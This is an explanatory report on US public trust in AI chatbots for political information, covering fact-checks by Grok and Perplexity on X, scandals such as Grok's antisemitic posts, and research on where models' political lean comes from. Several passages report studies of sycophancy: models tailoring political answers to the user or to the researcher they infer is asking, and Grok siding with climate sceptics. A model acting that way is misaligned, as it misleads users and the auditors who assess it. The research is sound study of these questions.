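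People often rely on sources they do not trust much. Social media was the most common daily source of information about the government, used by 42% of adults, but only 12% trusted it highly. The same must be true of some chatbot users, since 11% of adults used chatbots daily and only 7% trusted them highly. At least a third or so of daily users therefore did not trust them highly, though this fraction is rough because the margin of error is 4.1 percentage points.

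In Haner's results, 57% of people who get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw information they thought was inaccurate. Plainspoke reports that 29% found it easy to tell what was true, 36% found it difficult and 34% were unsure. These results could reflect healthy caution, but the poll cannot show whether people's trust matches the chatbots' accuracy, because Pew did not check the chatbot answers they had read. A user who spots real mistakes and one who rejects correct answers because they are unwelcome would both say they had seen inaccurate information.

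Use and trust tend to go together. Among voters under 35, 21% planned to ask a chatbot about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65, and younger voters also rated AI's accuracy higher. These figures cannot show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust, and growing up with the technology may have encouraged both. Comparing the 2024 and 2026 polls cannot show this either, because the models improved between them and the pollsters interviewed different people each time.

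### Party differences and the question of bias

In 2026 Republicans trusted AI about as much as Democrats did or slightly more, although one would expect them to trust it less if many had noticed a left-leaning bias in chatbots. The Center Square reports that 39% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents trusted AI "a great deal" on politics and current events. These figures probably combine the two most favourable answers, because they would otherwise be hard to reconcile with the 57% of all voters who had little or no trust. The poll included about 1,000 people from each party, so the five-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is only slightly more than chance could produce.

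Other questions about AI show a similar pattern. In the Change Research poll, 54% of Republicans said they were very unlikely to ask a chatbot about candidates, compared with 60% of Democrats and 68% of independents. In 2025, Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found no major party difference in how often users saw inaccurate news from chatbots. People tend to call information inaccurate when they see it as hostile to their views (the hostile media effect), so a party difference would be expected if chatbots were visibly slanted toward one side.

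Republicans have also warmed to AI in general. According to Axios (2026), 44% of them said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on the same Harris poll, notes that the parties had viewed AI companies in roughly the same way two years earlier. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar change in confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly. The parties did not differ meaningfully in 2024, but by February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked that confidence.

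Axios suggests that President Trump's support for AI may be reassuring his party. It also suggests that age plays a part, because younger voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. In its poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. Neither explanation involves chatbots' answers. A Democrat can distrust AI because it might take her job and still find its answers on gun laws fair. Dale could be among the 44% who have come to like AI more and still object to the reply about background checks.

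The Center Square's question about whether people trust AI to be "accurate and unbiased" combines several beliefs. Someone who thinks chatbots make random mistakes and someone who thinks they favour Democrats can both say they don't trust it. To measure perceived slant directly, pollsters would do better to ask whether a named chatbot's answers favour Democrats, Republicans or neither, and to let people say they have no idea.

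Pollsters also need to separate trust in a chatbot from trust in the people behind it. In October 2026, YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) asked about a chatbot run by the federal government to answer questions about government services. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about the heads of major AI companies. A person could trust the chatbot but not the leaders, or the reverse, and neither answer would show what that person thinks of ChatGPT's account of a ballot measure.

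### Trust that follows whoever is in charge

Most Americans say that agreement matters little when they judge information. In the AP-NORC poll, 63% said it was extremely or very important that factual information give more than one viewpoint, while 21% said it was that important for the information to be something they agree with. Only 12% said they would be very likely to consider something factual because it came from someone they agree with politically. If people judge sources the way they say they do, they should trust balanced AI answers more than partisan ones.

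AP-NORC's results on the federal government cast doubt on that self-description. The slides of AP-NORC give the share of each group that trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount in three polls:

| Poll | President at the time | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Trump | 48% | 35% | 56% |
| July–August 2024 | Biden | 26% | 37% | 72% |
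| July–August 2026 | Trump | 49% | 41% | 41% |

Republicans' trust in the agencies fell by 22 points under a Democratic president and rose by 23 under a Republican one, while Democrats' trust rose by 16 points and then fell by 31. Each poll included a few hundred people from each party, which gives a margin of error of about seven points for a party's figure, so chance cannot explain changes this large. Independents' trust changed far less. Few people in either party trust the agencies strongly. In 2026, only 9% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats trusted them "a great deal" or "quite a bit", and the others counted as trusting in the table reported moderate trust.

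The obvious explanation is that people trust the same agencies more when their own side controls them. Another is that the information changed, since a new administration replaces officials, rewrites guidance and removes web pages. Democrats may then have had good reason to trust the agencies less in 2026. But a general fall in quality should also have lowered trust among independents and Republicans, unless they didn't notice or didn't mind.

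The share of Republicans who thought the president's political beliefs influenced federal information a great deal or quite a bit rose from 45% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while Republicans' trust in the agencies nearly doubled. A ten-point rise is close to the smallest that a poll of this size can detect. If the rise is real, Republicans may have perceived more political influence and trusted the agencies more, which is difficult to explain if people trust a source less once they see its bias. They may have thought the influence corrected an earlier bias.

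Opinions about government oversight of AI changed in a similar way. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026. Among Democrats it rose by 20 points, to 74%. Partisan feelings about the White House evidently affect views on AI policy. Their effect on trust in a chatbot's answers depends on whether users connect the chatbot with a political figure, and few chatbots are as easy to connect with one as Musk's Grok.

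### Fact-checks on X

Anyone on X can tag the chatbots Grok or Perplexity in a reply to ask whether a post is true, and the bot answers publicly. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected all 1,671,841 such requests made in English between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. The question in the paper's title was the most common message to Grok in the six months after its integration into X, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

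Unlike polls, these records capture what people did, but they show less about what people thought. Some users tag Grok as a joke or to embarrass an opponent, and others may ask for a fact-check with no intention of accepting it. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* quotes a user who replied that Grok was "full of it" after seeing it correct a claim about some photographs. A request is evidence of reliance only if the person then acts on the answer, for example by deleting a post, and a count of requests doesn't record that.

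Republicans were more likely to use Grok, and Democrats were more likely to use Perplexity. Rand put the differences at 59% for Grok and 16% for Perplexity. Renault and colleagues see this as a sign of emerging polarization in attitudes toward particular models. Trust is one possible reason. More Republicans may also follow Musk and so see Grok's replies more often, or they may spend more time in discussions where people tag it.

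Both bots, including Grok, rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary raters did the same in earlier research. Posts by Republicans were also about twice as likely to be the target of a request for a check, and users of both parties were more likely to request checks on them. The difference in ratings doesn't establish whether the bots were biased, because posts from one party may contain more false claims and users choose which posts the bots check. But it is evidence against the idea that Grok simply told its owner's political allies what they wanted to hear.

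Renault and colleagues then compared the bots with each other and with people. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The remaining third fell in between. A user who wants a particular verdict therefore has some chance of getting it by asking the other bot.

For 100 of the posts, the researchers also had ratings from human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. Both rates were significantly below the 64.0% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other, which is a fairer standard than 100%. Versions of Grok accessed directly through xAI's programming interface did better, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. Something in how X ran the public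 bot apparently made its verdicts less reliable than those of the underlying model, so a test of the model would have overstated the quality of what users saw.

The team also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans to test how people respond to a bot's verdict, which counts of requests could not show. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to the fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

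This is the study's best evidence that a chatbot's reputation matters separately from its words, and it resembles the result Hovland and Weiss got when they attributed identical articles to Oppenheimer or *Pravda*. The experiment measured whether people believed the claim, so it tested persuasion and showed only indirectly what they thought of the bot. One party may have believed Grok more after learning its name, the other may have believed it less, or both may have happened.

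Perplexity's users also leaned toward one party, yet reactions to its name did not split along party lines. So a bot's audience is a poor guide to how the wider public will react to its name. A likely reason is that many Americans have an opinion of Musk and few have one of Perplexity. If so, a company with an obscure owner has an advantage with sceptical readers, but it could lose that advantage as soon as its owner becomes a political figure. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* examined what happens when the bot itself is set to favour one side.

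Growing use of the bots may have reduced activity on Community Notes, the programme in which X's users write corrections and rate each other's. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the trend from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project activity for the three months after it. The numbers of contributors, requests for notes, notes written and ratings were all below the projection. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall but say that their data do not show what caused it. Other changes on X at the time could have contributed, as could an existing decline that was speeding up.

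If Grok did replace some of these notes, X's users got faster answers, but from a system whose name divides them and which doesn't require agreement across political lines, as notes do. They also got many more answers, since most posts never get a note.

### Three controversies

If perceived bias reduces trust, trust in a chatbot should fall after a political scandal about it. Testing this requires measurements of trust in that particular chatbot from before and after the scandal, which are hard to find.

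In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it produced images that included racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War. Critics on the right took the images as proof of a political agenda. AP-NORC had asked in October 2023 how confident people were that information from AI chatbots was reliable and factual, and asked a similar question in the summer of 2024. The share with little or no confidence went from 61% to 64%, which is within the margin of error, so the polls show no clear drop in confidence in AI generally after the episode. AP-NORC did not ask about Gemini in either poll, and people may have lost trust in it but not in its rivals.

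Grok's worst episode came after its owner, Elon Musk, objected to its answers. In June 2025, after a gunman had killed a Minnesota politician and her husband, Musk wrote on X that "the far left is murderously violent". Grok told users that the evidence did not support this, and Musk complained that it was "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it (Fast Company, 2025). In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". *AI's Political Architecture* attributes the posts to hasty changes that Musk had pushed through.

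People kept using Grok after the scandal. In the last seven days of August 2025, more than 7.1 million posts on X prompted an interaction with it, compared with the 2.3 million Al Jazeera had reported for an earlier week. The two counts may rest on different methods, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but there is no sign of a collapse in them. General confidence in AI information also rose between AP-NORC's polls of 2024 and 2026, which were taken before and after the scandal. However, use can grow for reasons unrelated to trust. X had put Grok in front of all its users, and some of those posts will have been attempts to provoke it into more outrageous replies.

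The QuitGPT campaign of early 2026 was more about OpenAI's politics than ChatGPT's answers. It urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, citing among other things a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports Trump. Opinion polls are too imprecise to detect most boycotts. Pew's February survey had a margin of error of 1.6 points, or about four million American adults, so a million people could have left ChatGPT without a visible change in the results. The survey put ChatGPT use at 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier, and many people could have left while overall use grew that much.

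To measure the effect of such an episode, researchers would have to ask the same people about several named chatbots before and after it. The scandal would be a plausible cause if trust in Grok fell while trust in Gemini and ChatGPT held steady, whereas a fall in trust in all of them would more likely come from news about AI as a whole. Subscription records would add evidence about reliance, but people who cancel in protest may still believe the chatbot's answers.

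### Trust in news and institutions

AI might also change how much people trust everything else they read, and some Americans expect it to. In the AP-NORC poll, 34% thought AI would make it harder to know which information about the government is true, 22% thought it would make it easier, and 43% expected no difference. These are forecasts, and the respondents might also misjudge how AI has already affected them.

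Trust in the news media did not fall as chatbots spread. Between AP-NORC's polls of 2024 and 2026, daily use of chatbots for information about the government nearly doubled, while the share of people with high trust in national newspapers went from 18% to 20% and in public broadcasters from 23% to 27%. The share with high trust in national television networks stayed at 22%. These changes in trust are all within the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Where Americans Get News Relates to How They Engage in Public Life* reports that trust in national and local news had risen over the previous year in both parties and all age groups, while trust in social media had hardly changed.

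AI could have affected trust even though the overall level held steady, but isolating that effect takes an experiment. AI could have reduced trust among some people while other events raised it among others, or it could have kept trust from rising. Trust in federal agencies moved much more, which shows how easily a change of government could hide any influence from chatbots.

Filipe Campante and his co-authors ran an experiment in 2025 with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. They showed a randomly chosen group how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Those readers became more worried about misinformation, and their trust in news, including the newspaper, fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. But their daily visits to its website and app rose by 2.5%, and after five months the newspaper had kept 1.1% more of them as subscribers. A poll would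 have recorded only the loss of trust. The researchers' explanation is that a reliable source becomes more valuable when fakes are common, even to readers who have grown more suspicious of everything they see.

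## Where a model's political lean comes from

Republicans trusted AI about as much as Democrats did in the 2026 polls, yet most tests of language models show a left lean. The lean could come from the pretraining text, the example answers or people's comparisons of answers, and researchers have found some evidence for each. They have also found that the size of the lean, and sometimes its direction, depends on the test used.

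### The text collection

An early experiment showed that text alone can shift a model's politics. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. The collections came from news sites and Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning from each source. The researchers scored each model before and after on the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10. Because RoBERTa can only fill in missing words, they had it supply the verb in a sentence agreeing or disagreeing with each statement.

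Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most of the shifts were much smaller, perhaps because there was little added text compared with the models' original training text. Because Feng and colleagues changed only the text, they could attribute the shifts to it. But they chose partisan text on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training text has a political lean.

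Most developers keep the text they train their models on private. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose developers publish theirs. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each collection and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Well over 90% of the documents were neutral, and most of those were not about politics.

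| Text | Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main collection | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, filtered collection | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2 | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
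| OLMo 3, compared answers | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Ceron and colleagues used language models to look for bias in the text that language models are trained on, which is a little circular. When they tested their classifiers on news articles that people had already labelled, the classifiers caught 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the table may understate the imbalance. A cruder count, based on the known politics of the news outlets in three of the pretraining collections, found an imbalance in the same direction.

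The models' answers resembled their training text. Ceron and colleagues compared the two on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, and found an average correlation of 0.88. Stances on law and order were the weakest in both. However, each correlation is based on only eight points, so Falcon's could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.46 and 0.98. A correlation also doesn't prove that balancing the text would produce a balanced model. Proving that would require something like Feng and colleagues' experiment on a modern model trained from scratch, which is very expensive.

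### The example answers

The example answers are the most lopsided text in the table, with left-leaning documents outnumbering right-leaning ones six to one. Few of these examples concern politics, but even a modest number can have a large effect. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) had already treated the selection of such data as a possible cause of political bias. OLMo 3's example answers took a stronger stance than its pretraining text on five of the eight issues.

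The evidence is mixed on whether post-training creates the lean. If it does, a model should be close to neutral before it and further left afterwards. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared tuned and untuned models using 88,110 responses from 11 models, and the tuned ones generally leaned further left. But OLMo 3 leaned in the same directions before post-training as after it, and post-training mostly made its stances firmer. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work, and had other models score the politics of their replies from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Alibaba's Qwen scored 25.7 before tuning and 26.1 after it. The scorers also gave a deliberately balanced reply 15.5, so the scores overstate how far left both versions of Qwen leaned.

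One reason for the disagreement is that untuned models are bad at answering questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that an earlier, untuned version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions it was given. A questionnaire with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements would place such a model exactly in the centre. If a tuned model then scores further left, tuning may have added a lean, or it may only have made the model coherent enough for an existing lean to show. Ceron and colleagues tried to solve this by collecting 2,160 answers to each statement, across 72 wordings, but they still describe the untuned models' answers as inconsistent.

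### Human comparisons and the reward model

After the example answers, developers use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model to score answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave three publicly available reward models 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Training an assistant to earn high scores from any of them would have tended to reward left-leaning answers.

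Those reward models had learned from people's preferences, which might have a political lean. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new ones only on true and false statements. They used four sets of facts, including encyclopedia entries and science questions, and three sizes of model, for 12 combinations. In 11 of them, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

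Fulay and colleagues examined two simple explanations for the lean, but its cause remains unknown. The first was that political items had slipped into the sets of facts, but these were rare (about 2% of one set and under 1% of the others), and the researchers had removed the ones they found. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements shared wording patterns, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model based only on short runs of words showed a similar lean on one of the four sets, which an AI had written, but not on the other three.

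The lean also varied by topic. Both kinds of reward model favoured the left on climate, energy and labour unions, but the right on taxes. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so they may not be the best case either side could make.

### How a small majority of raters can decide nearly every answer

Even a slight preference among raters can greatly affect the finished model. Suppose raters compare two answers to the question about background checks. Answer L gives only the case for the checks, answer C gives only the case against them, and 60% of raters prefer L.

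The usual method gives each answer a score, called its reward, chosen so that the gap between two scores matches how often people prefer one answer to the other:

gap in reward = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

Developers then adjust the assistant to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The number β (beta) sets the size of that penalty. With a large β the assistant stays close to its starting point, and with a small β it chases the reward. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that the best possible solution to this problem gives each answer a probability proportional to

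starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If the model was equally likely to give L or C at the start, and β is 0.1, then

odds of L against C = exp(0.405 / 0.1) = 57.7

probability of L = 57.7 / (57.7 + 1) = 98.3%

The 40% of raters who preferred C have almost no influence on what users read. Dividing by 0.1 is the same as multiplying by ten, and multiplying inside an exponential means raising the raters' odds of 1.5 to the tenth power. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power lies between 10 and 100. The same formula gives these results for other cases:

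| Share of raters who prefer L | Probability of L if β = 1 | If β = 0.1 | If β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The assistant reproduces the raters' division of opinion only at β = 1. With no penalty, it would always give the answer that a 51% majority preferred, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is this kind of training.) The result also depends on the model's starting point. If pretraining had left a model that gave answer C nine times out of ten, the same 60% majority at β = 0.1 would raise L from 10% to 87%.

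The formula describes an ideal solution that real training only approaches, and real raters choose among answers that differ in length, clarity and tone as well as politics. Amplification can also be useful when one answer is simply better and some raters were careless, because following the majority corrects their mistakes. Raters disagree in 37% of cases in one well-known set of comparisons, and researchers think much of this is random error. Amplification does harm where raters disagree about values, because the assistant then presents one side's view as though hardly anyone disputed it.

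The example shows that raters would need to lean only slightly left to make a model lean left, but it isn't evidence that real raters do. If 60% of raters preferred a balanced answer to a one-sided one, the same arithmetic would make almost all of the model's answers balanced. This is one reason developers who want a neutral model pay attention to what their raters reward.

Training can amplify raters' preference for agreement in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters tend to favour answers that affirm the user's stated view, the reward model will learn to favour agreement, and training the assistant to score well on that model can make it more sycophantic. The same training could therefore produce a model that leans left by default and also shifts toward each user's opinions.

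### Questionnaires and their critics

Most claims that a model leans left come from giving it a political questionnaire. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a tool that tells German voters which parties they agree with. The models' answers aligned with left-leaning parties, most strongly for the larger models, but they also changed with the language of the questions. *Only a Little to the Left* found that the Political Compass exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5, and that measures of bias were often unstable when the prompt changed. Answers that change with the wording of a question are weak evidence of a committed partisan position.

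Questionnaires also ask about policies in the abstract. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss questionnaire, which candidates for parliament also fill in, with their answers on real referendums. On the questionnaire, 66 models clustered left of the centre of parliament. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums and told them to answer yes or no. Across the eight models that mostly complied, agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 points higher than with the centre party on the questionnaire but 22 points lower on the referendums.

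Part of that swing comes from replacing a four-point scale with a yes or no. Grok and Mistral also rejected almost everything, voting yes on 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals respectively. Both turned down progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which looks more like caution about change than an ideology. GPT-5.4 matched the public's verdict on 97.9% of the votes, but it may have seen many of the results in its training text, in which case its votes are weak evidence of its politics. The comparison shows that a questionnaire score is a poor guide to how the models handle a concrete proposal, though it doesn't prove that they are centrists.

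People are more likely to ask a chatbot to write a speech or a summary than to ask how it would vote. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested six models on writing tasks in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from Swedish voting guides, with 77 kinds of task, such as an opinion piece or a press release. They worded each combination in three ways (neutral, in favour and against), which made 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to 2 (entirely for it).

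When the request was neutral, OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, and Grok did so on only 9. Grok also differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. Grok scored 1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged 0.83. But all six models usually wrote what the user asked for when the request specified a side, so their default lean matters most for users who, like Ruth and Dale, don't specify one.

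The Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, came out closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically reliable. For Grok, the centre-right Moderates were almost tied with the Social Democrats. The measure itself favours such a result, because Bruinsma and colleagues coded every party as clearly for or against each proposal. A model that wrote only balanced text would score 0 throughout and come out closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever its ideology. They had also not yet finished checking the scoring model against human readers. The Swedish results are therefore better evidence of how the models differ than of which party any of them favours.

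In countries with many parties, a left–right score can also miss what a model supports. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models reacted to 4,600 posts by government and opposition politicians in 23 countries. Most of the models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party, a preference that a test built around American party politics would not detect.

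### Answers that depend on who is asking

A questionnaire might also measure how a model's answers shift to suit the person who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put standard survey questions to six models and changed only a short introduction. Without an introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77% of the 500 most partisan questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43% when the introduction came from "a conservative Republican" and rose to between 85 and 93% when it came from "a progressive Democrat".

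Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models which answer the person asking would want to hear. When the questioner gave no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a questioner who declared themselves progressive. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models nearly always named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. This suggests that the left lean in many published tests arises partly because models give the answers they predict such a questioner would want to hear.

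The case is suggestive but not conclusive. Models that already agree with Democrats on three quarters of the questions have less room to move left than right, which explains at least some of the difference between the two introductions. A model's report about what a questioner wants may also have little to do with how it produced its answer. A model could also take the introduction "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican would.

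Timoneda's audit avoids that ambiguity because the scripted users never name a party. Each user chats with the system for several turns and mentions in passing an opinion on a topic such as abortion. The user then asks whether abortion should be legal and presses twice for a direct answer. Timoneda randomly assigned the users' opinions and ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and opinion, 7,500 in total. Two of the six systems tested also classified and scored the replies, but the main results held with either one's scores alone.

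Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if the system takes no position, even if it sets out both sides at length. Others would call many of these refusals balanced answers, so a high refusal rate is not necessarily a fault. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT refused only 7% of the time, while the other five systems refused 76% to 100% of the time.

GPT's answers on abortion averaged 6.79 when it had no information about the user, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The average rose to 8.40 with strongly liberal users and fell to 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. DeepSeek seldom took a position, but when it did, its answers scored 8.21 with strongly liberal users and 0.09 with strongly conservative ones. Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and 3% of its replies to everyone else.

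The six systems can adapt their answers to the user, but they mostly don't when the subject is sensitive. All six moved toward the user's taste on pineapple pizza, but condemned Nazism even when the user was sympathetic to it. Most kept to the scientific consensus on climate change whoever was asking. Grok, however, gave sceptics weaker answers than it gave a user with no stated view, and it took the sceptics' side outright in about a quarter of its replies to them.

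Grok also changed between releases, which shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and repeated it on Grok 4.3 in July. When the older version took a position, it agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. The newer version still moved toward conservatives but no longer toward liberals, and its answers to liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. If refusals count as the midpoint, the overall averages of the two releases are 5.10 and 4.72, so an ordinary bias score would have shown almost no change. The February conversations were not part of the preregistered plan, and the comparison cannot show whether xAI intended the change.

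Chatbots that remember their users can carry such adjustments from one conversation into the next. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, stored typically Republican or Democratic opinions in either the memory or the settings of ChatGPT accounts, then asked about other subjects in new chats. Answers to the Republican accounts more often mentioned the economy and local matters, while answers to the Democratic accounts more often mentioned democracy and global matters. The study covered only eight questions and a handful of accounts, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure its size.

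If Dale had told the chatbot about his hunting trips the week before, he might have received a different reply about background checks and had no reason to complain. He could not have known that Ruth's reply was different, because each user sees only their own. Researchers did not ask users anything in these tests, so they would have to show people the answers to find out whether they notice a lean or mind it.

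### Competing explanations

Conservative critics often say that technology companies build their politics into their models. Developers do make political choices. They write rules about which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion, and raters apply those rules to thousands of cases. Grok moved in the direction its company, xAI, wanted, which suggests that a company can change its model's political lean. But Grok's history also suggests that a model can lean left without a left-wing developer. According to Timoneda, an early test in 2023 found that even Grok leaned left, and xAI then promised to make it more neutral. Among Barmettler's 66 models, those from China, the United States and elsewhere had similar positions on the Swiss questionnaire, which is hard to explain by the politics of any one company.

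The make-up of the training text explains this similarity better, since developers everywhere draw on much of the same internet. Ceron and colleagues found that even text collections chosen to have no overlap contained nearly the same stances. This explanation also fits the left lean of OLMo 3 before post-training. Its main weakness is that the best evidence for modern models is correlational.

Raters could plausibly cause the lean, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Arithmetically, a small majority of raters would be enough to produce it, and the reward models trained on human preferences did lean left. But a reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model, so the lean could have come from that model. The reward models trained only on facts support this possibility, because they leaned left too.

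Those same results also support the argument that a truthful model will seem partisan because some facts favour one side. On climate change this is partly right. A model that reports the scientific consensus will agree with Democrats more often than with Republicans, and moving it to the midpoint between the parties would make it less accurate. The argument works less well for labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and it cannot explain why reward models trained on facts gave higher scores to right-leaning statements about taxes. A model may also have learned from its training text that people who write in a scientific or factual style tend to hold left-leaning views, and so give similar scores to factual and left-leaning statements. In that case the lean would come from who writes such text and would not be evidence that the views are true.

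These explanations can all be correct for different topics, and each has a different remedy. A developer can add right-leaning text, recruit raters with other views or rewrite the rules. None of these changes should alter the number a model gives for how many barred buyers a background check stops, but they could affect whether its answer includes the problem of enforcement, which was missing from the reply to Ruth and Dale.

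## How people rate political answers without knowing the source

Several research teams have asked Americans to rate AI answers to political questions, without telling them which model wrote each one, to learn how readers perceive a model's political lean. Hiding the name matters because people also react to the name, as they did with fact-checks from Grok. The ratings mostly measure perceived slant and approval, and sometimes stated trust.

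### Perceived slant in 24 models

In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements, or about 18 each, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The questions gave the models a choice between two policies, such as raising the federal minimum wage significantly or leaving it at its current level (Shibu, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, 2025).

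Participants compared answers from two models. They said which was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The researchers averaged the judgements into a slant score for each model, which is negative if the model seems to favour Democrats and positive if it seems to favour Republicans.

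As an illustration, suppose that each judgement counts as −1 for a Democratic slant, +1 for a Republican slant and 0 for none. If 30 readers in 100 see a Democratic slant in a model's answers, 13 see a Republican one and 57 see none, then

slant = (−30 + 13) / 100 = −0.17

OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. Under this scoring, more than half of the readers could have seen no slant in its answers, but the average reader saw a Democratic slant on 27 of the 30 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. The average reader saw a Democratic slant in its answers on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21.

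When the researchers grouped the models by company, readers perceived the strongest left lean in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company advertises its neutrality. Harrison reports that ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ reliably from neutral, and that Anthropic's and Meta's fell between those and xAI's.

Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are the best evidence in the study that the answers themselves leaned left. The Republicans' ratings alone could reflect a hostile media effect, in which partisans see fair coverage as slanted against them, but that effect should have made Democrats see a slant to the right. The size of the lean is less certain than its direction, since Republicans and Democrats rated it differently.

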